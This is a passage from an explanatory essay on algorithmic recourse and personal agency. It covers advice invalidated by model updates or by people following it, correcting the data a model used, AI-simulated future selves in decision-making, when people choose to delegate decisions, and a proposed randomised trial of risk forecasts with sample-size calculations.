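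König and colleagues would recommend only actions that are likely to improve the real outcome. This requires still more causal knowledge, because the developer must know how each action affects both the model's inputs and the outcome itself, such as diabetes or repayment. If the developer doesn't know an action's effect on the outcome, they should leave it off the list and tell users that the effect is unknown.

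### Advice that expires

If Dana saves $500 a month, she will need 14 months to save the extra $7,000, and the bank may have updated its model by then. Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, found that updates can invalidate earlier advice, and proved under simplifying assumptions that advice to make the smallest sufficient change is the most likely to fail. Such a change takes a person just past the line between refusal and approval, so a small shift in the line can leave her on the wrong side. If the bank raises its threshold from 40 points to 42, Dana will still be $1,000 short after 14 months of saving.

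A bank could build in a margin by telling her to save $8,000. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, from 2021, proposes a method for searching for changes that would still work after a range of possible updates to the model. But a margin requires everyone to do more, including people for whom a smaller change would have been enough.

Even if the model stays the same, the world may change while a person is acting on its advice. A degree takes years to earn, and inflation can alter what a salary is worth in the meantime. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (De Toni, Teso and colleagues, 2024) shows that even methods designed to cope with uncertainty can fail when such trends continue. The paper's alternative method takes time into account, but it needs a reasonable forecast of the trends.

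Advice can also stop working because people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that uses a model to screen applicants for programming jobs. Good programmers often have a master's degree or a busy account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so the model uses both to predict skill. If the company advises rejected applicants to be more active on GitHub, many will use tools that generate activity automatically. Activity then becomes a poor sign of skill, and the next version of the model no longer uses it. A master's degree should remain a useful sign because studying for one teaches people to program.

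The researchers simulated this with data on college students' grades. When applicants followed advice from standard methods and the college then retrained its model, their acceptance rate fell by nearly 80%. The rate didn't change when the advice covered only causes of good grades. The researchers had deliberately made the less useful changes easier, so the simulation shows how badly such advice can fail but doesn't estimate how badly it usually fails.

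*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) calls advice that keeps failing in this way "moving goalposts". It proposes designing the model and its advice together, so that the model gives people less reason to do things like open dummy credit cards. Simulations with credit data support this approach, but no real applicants took part.

For Dana, the simplest protection would be a promise with a date: "If you have $35,000 in savings by next December and nothing else has changed, we will approve you." König and colleagues argue that recourse must either stay valid or have a clear expiry date. They also note that a lender commits itself to bad loans if it guarantees approval for changes that don't improve repayment. A bank therefore has good reason to promise approval only for changes that make people more likely to repay.

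Updates to a health app can be discouraging too. Dana might exercise for six months and see her risk rise from 38% to 41% because the developer changed the model. The app should recalculate her earlier risk with the new model so she can tell whether her efforts made a difference.

### Correcting the facts and setting one's own goals

The example so far assumes that the bank's facts are right. If the default on Dana's record belongs to someone else, she doesn't need to save anything, because correcting the record raises her score to 56. The bank should therefore show her the facts it used before it recommends any changes. Otherwise she could spend 14 months making up for another person's default.

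Even if the facts are accurate, she may want to contest the decision. She might argue, for example, that a default caused by illness six years ago shouldn't count against her. König and colleagues point out that contesting a decision requires different information from recourse. She has to know what the model relied on, including things she can't change, while recourse requires only a short list of useful steps. If the bank told her only to save $7,000, it would give her recourse but hide the 30 points she lost for the default.

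Corrections are easier to allow when nobody else relies on the forecast. If Dana took off her watch at 3 a.m. and it recorded a short night, she should be able to enter the correct hours and see her readiness score change. The watch can usually accept her correction without the evidence a bank would need before deleting a default.

People also need a say in which changes count as easy. Ustun's method assumes by default that shifting any fact by one percentile is equally hard. Dana may find it much easier to take on extra work than to sell her car, and she knows this better than the bank does.

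User studies suggest that people value this kind of input. According to *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, a 2026 paper on personalized recourse, people prefer personalized plans to generic ones. In one study it describes, participants benefited more from setting limits, such as ruling out a change or giving an acceptable range, than from ranking their priorities. People also generally find being told what would have to change more useful than a list of the factors behind a decision, though perhaps not when the suggested change doesn't suit their needs.

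But more options can be confusing. *Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse*, a 2024 paper, discusses an earlier study in which people liked asking "what if" questions, but the resulting plans were sometimes counterintuitive. A few direct questions about what a person can't or won't change may work better than many sliders.

Satisfaction with a plan is a poor measure of control. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* describes another study in which people who found a recommendation reasonable were much more likely to accept the automated decision. A lender could exploit this by attaching a sensible-looking plan to an unfair refusal. To learn whether recourse increases control, researchers would have to check whether people carry out their plans and whether they then get the loan.

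The forecast may also serve a goal that the user doesn't share. A watch might treat a high readiness score as the goal every morning, even though Dana is training for a marathon and expects to be tired for three weeks. If she can tell the watch about her plan, it can compare her score with what is normal at that stage of training.

### Meeting several future selves

When a decision is personal, as with the two flats, there may be no correct answer. An AI could instead help people imagine where each choice might lead. *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 192 Americans aged 18 to 28 who were each undecided between two options, such as law school and medical school.

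The researchers randomly divided them into five groups. A control group thought about the decision in their usual way for as long as they liked. The others spent at least seven minutes talking to AI-generated versions of themselves 30 years older, with aged faces and cloned voices. One group met a self who had chosen option A, another met a self who had chosen option B, and a third met both. The last group met both and a self who had chosen option C, which the AI had devised from the person's goals and values.

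| Future selves shown | Change in preference | Share who made it | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | Moved to A | 18.4% | 8.1% |
| B only | Moved to B | 15.4% | 5.3% |
| A and B | Moved to A or B | 34.2% | 10.8% |
| A, B and C | Chose a new option | 20.0% | 2.7% |

The differences in the first two rows were not significant at the usual threshold. The first, seven people out of 38 against three out of 37, could easily be chance. The differences in the last two rows were significant, but the last is also based on few people (eight out of 40 against one out of 37).

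Showing people more than one path seems to have made them readier to reconsider. In contrast, many people in Naito and Shirado's experiments gave up a sure gain when they believed an AI had already predicted their choice. But nobody in the avatar study's control group received a suggestion for a third option, so a sentence on a screen might have worked as well as a talking avatar. The avatar study also recorded only what people said they preferred that day, so it can't show whether they acted on that preference or chose better.

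Participants rated their sense of agency before and after. It rose in the group that met only option B's future self, but the change did not differ significantly between groups. With 37 to 40 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only fairly large differences, of about *d* = 0.65 or more. People who began with a stronger sense of agency were, if anything, more likely to change their minds.

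The obvious danger is that a tool could steer people towards a particular choice. Poonsiriwong and colleagues designed every future self to describe a life that had turned out well, so a service that showed only one would be advertising that path. They give the example of a careers app that favours its partner employers. Users might find the influence hard to notice because it comes in their own voice.

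They recommend showing several paths by default, making clear that these are simulations, and letting users flag, edit or regenerate anything that seems wrong. These are sensible precautions, but showing several paths doesn't remove the developer's influence, because someone still decides which paths to include. If Dana's assistant suggests a third flat, she should know how it chose that flat and whether a letting agent paid for the suggestion.

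### Handing over a decision willingly

People don't always want more control. In *Beyond algorithm aversion*, Schaap and Bosse (2025) report three experiments, each with about 210 participants, on when people prefer to delegate decisions. In the first, participants imagined investing part of their income through either an algorithm or a human expert. The expected return was either 3% or 21%, and participants either had the final say or didn't.

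| Experiment | Variation in preference explained by benefits | Explained by control |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined investment | 20–26% | 1–2% |
| Investment of a real £1 | 21–25% | Less than 1%, not significant |
| Imagined dating service | 8–10% | 13–15% |

When money was at stake, people mostly chose the option with the higher return, whether or not it left them the final say. They cared more about control when an algorithm or expert was choosing a date for them.

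The comparison between money and dating is not quite fair, though, because the better investment offered seven times the return of the worse one, while the better dating service was 95% accurate and the worse one 75%. Control might have mattered more to investors if the gap in returns had been smaller. With only £1 at stake, they also had little reason to worry about losing control.

Still, the results suggest that people can give up control for good reasons. If Dana lets a well-tested watch plan her rest days because she has better things to think about, she decides less for herself, but she has chosen this, much as someone chooses to hire an accountant. It would be more worrying if she had come to follow the watch without noticing, or couldn't easily stop. A tool can help by asking before it takes over a decision, reporting what it has decided, and letting her take the decision back at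 any time.

### A test a developer could run

A developer could find out whether a forecast makes users passive, and whether giving them options helps. Suppose the maker of Dana's diabetes app calculates everyone's risk but doesn't show it yet. It separates users with high forecasts from those with low ones, then randomly divides each set into three groups:

- **No forecast:** general health advice and activity tracking, with the forecast available when the trial ends.
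- **Forecast alone:** the same advice and tracking, plus the person's risk.
- **Forecast with options:** all of this, plus estimates of what different changes would achieve, and ways to correct the data, rule out changes and dispute the result.

Users would have to agree in advance to a possible delay, and the developer shouldn't withhold any result that calls for prompt treatment. As in any disclosure trial, the developer should compare high-risk users only with other high-risk users.

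The app would measure perceived control before the forecast, immediately after it, and three, six and twelve months later. It should use separate questions for whether people think they can exercise and whether they think exercise would lower their risk. It would also record whether they choose their own plan or accept the default. Everyone would wear the same activity tracker. The developer should name one main outcome in advance.

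If the forecast lowered perceived control among high-risk users but the options restored it, that would be good evidence for offering options. If the options raised perceived control but not activity, they might only be reassuring people. Adding a fourth group that gets the options but no forecast would test whether the forecast adds anything. Trials of genetic counselling have often left this unclear.

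*Agency Over Time* (Sarraf and Iden, 2026) describes a planned experiment with some of the same features. For four weeks, people will use an AI writing assistant that either waits for them to start or starts by itself, and that gives them either a little or a lot of control over how it behaves. The researchers expect people to feel more agency when they start the interaction themselves, and expect extra control to reduce the loss of agency when the AI starts. The experiment could show whether such effects last beyond one session, though it doesn't involve forecasts about people.

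The number of participants needed depends on the smallest effect the developer wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of *d* between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about 15.7 / *d*² people, or slightly more when groups are small. The last column allows for 30% of participants dropping out.

| Difference to detect | People per group | All six groups | To recruit |
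|---|---|---|---|
| *d* = 0.5 | 64 | 384 | About 550 |
| *d* = 0.3 | 175 | 1,050 | 1,500 |
| *d* = 0.2 | 393 | 2,358 | About 3,370 |

The smallest trial would probably miss the effects that matter here. In the Fenland trial, for example, perceived control dropped by only about 0.15 standard deviations, and reliably detecting a difference that small would take about 700 people per group. The developer might also want to know whether options help high-risk users more than low-risk ones. That means comparing two differences, and detecting a gap of the same size would take about twice as many people in each group.
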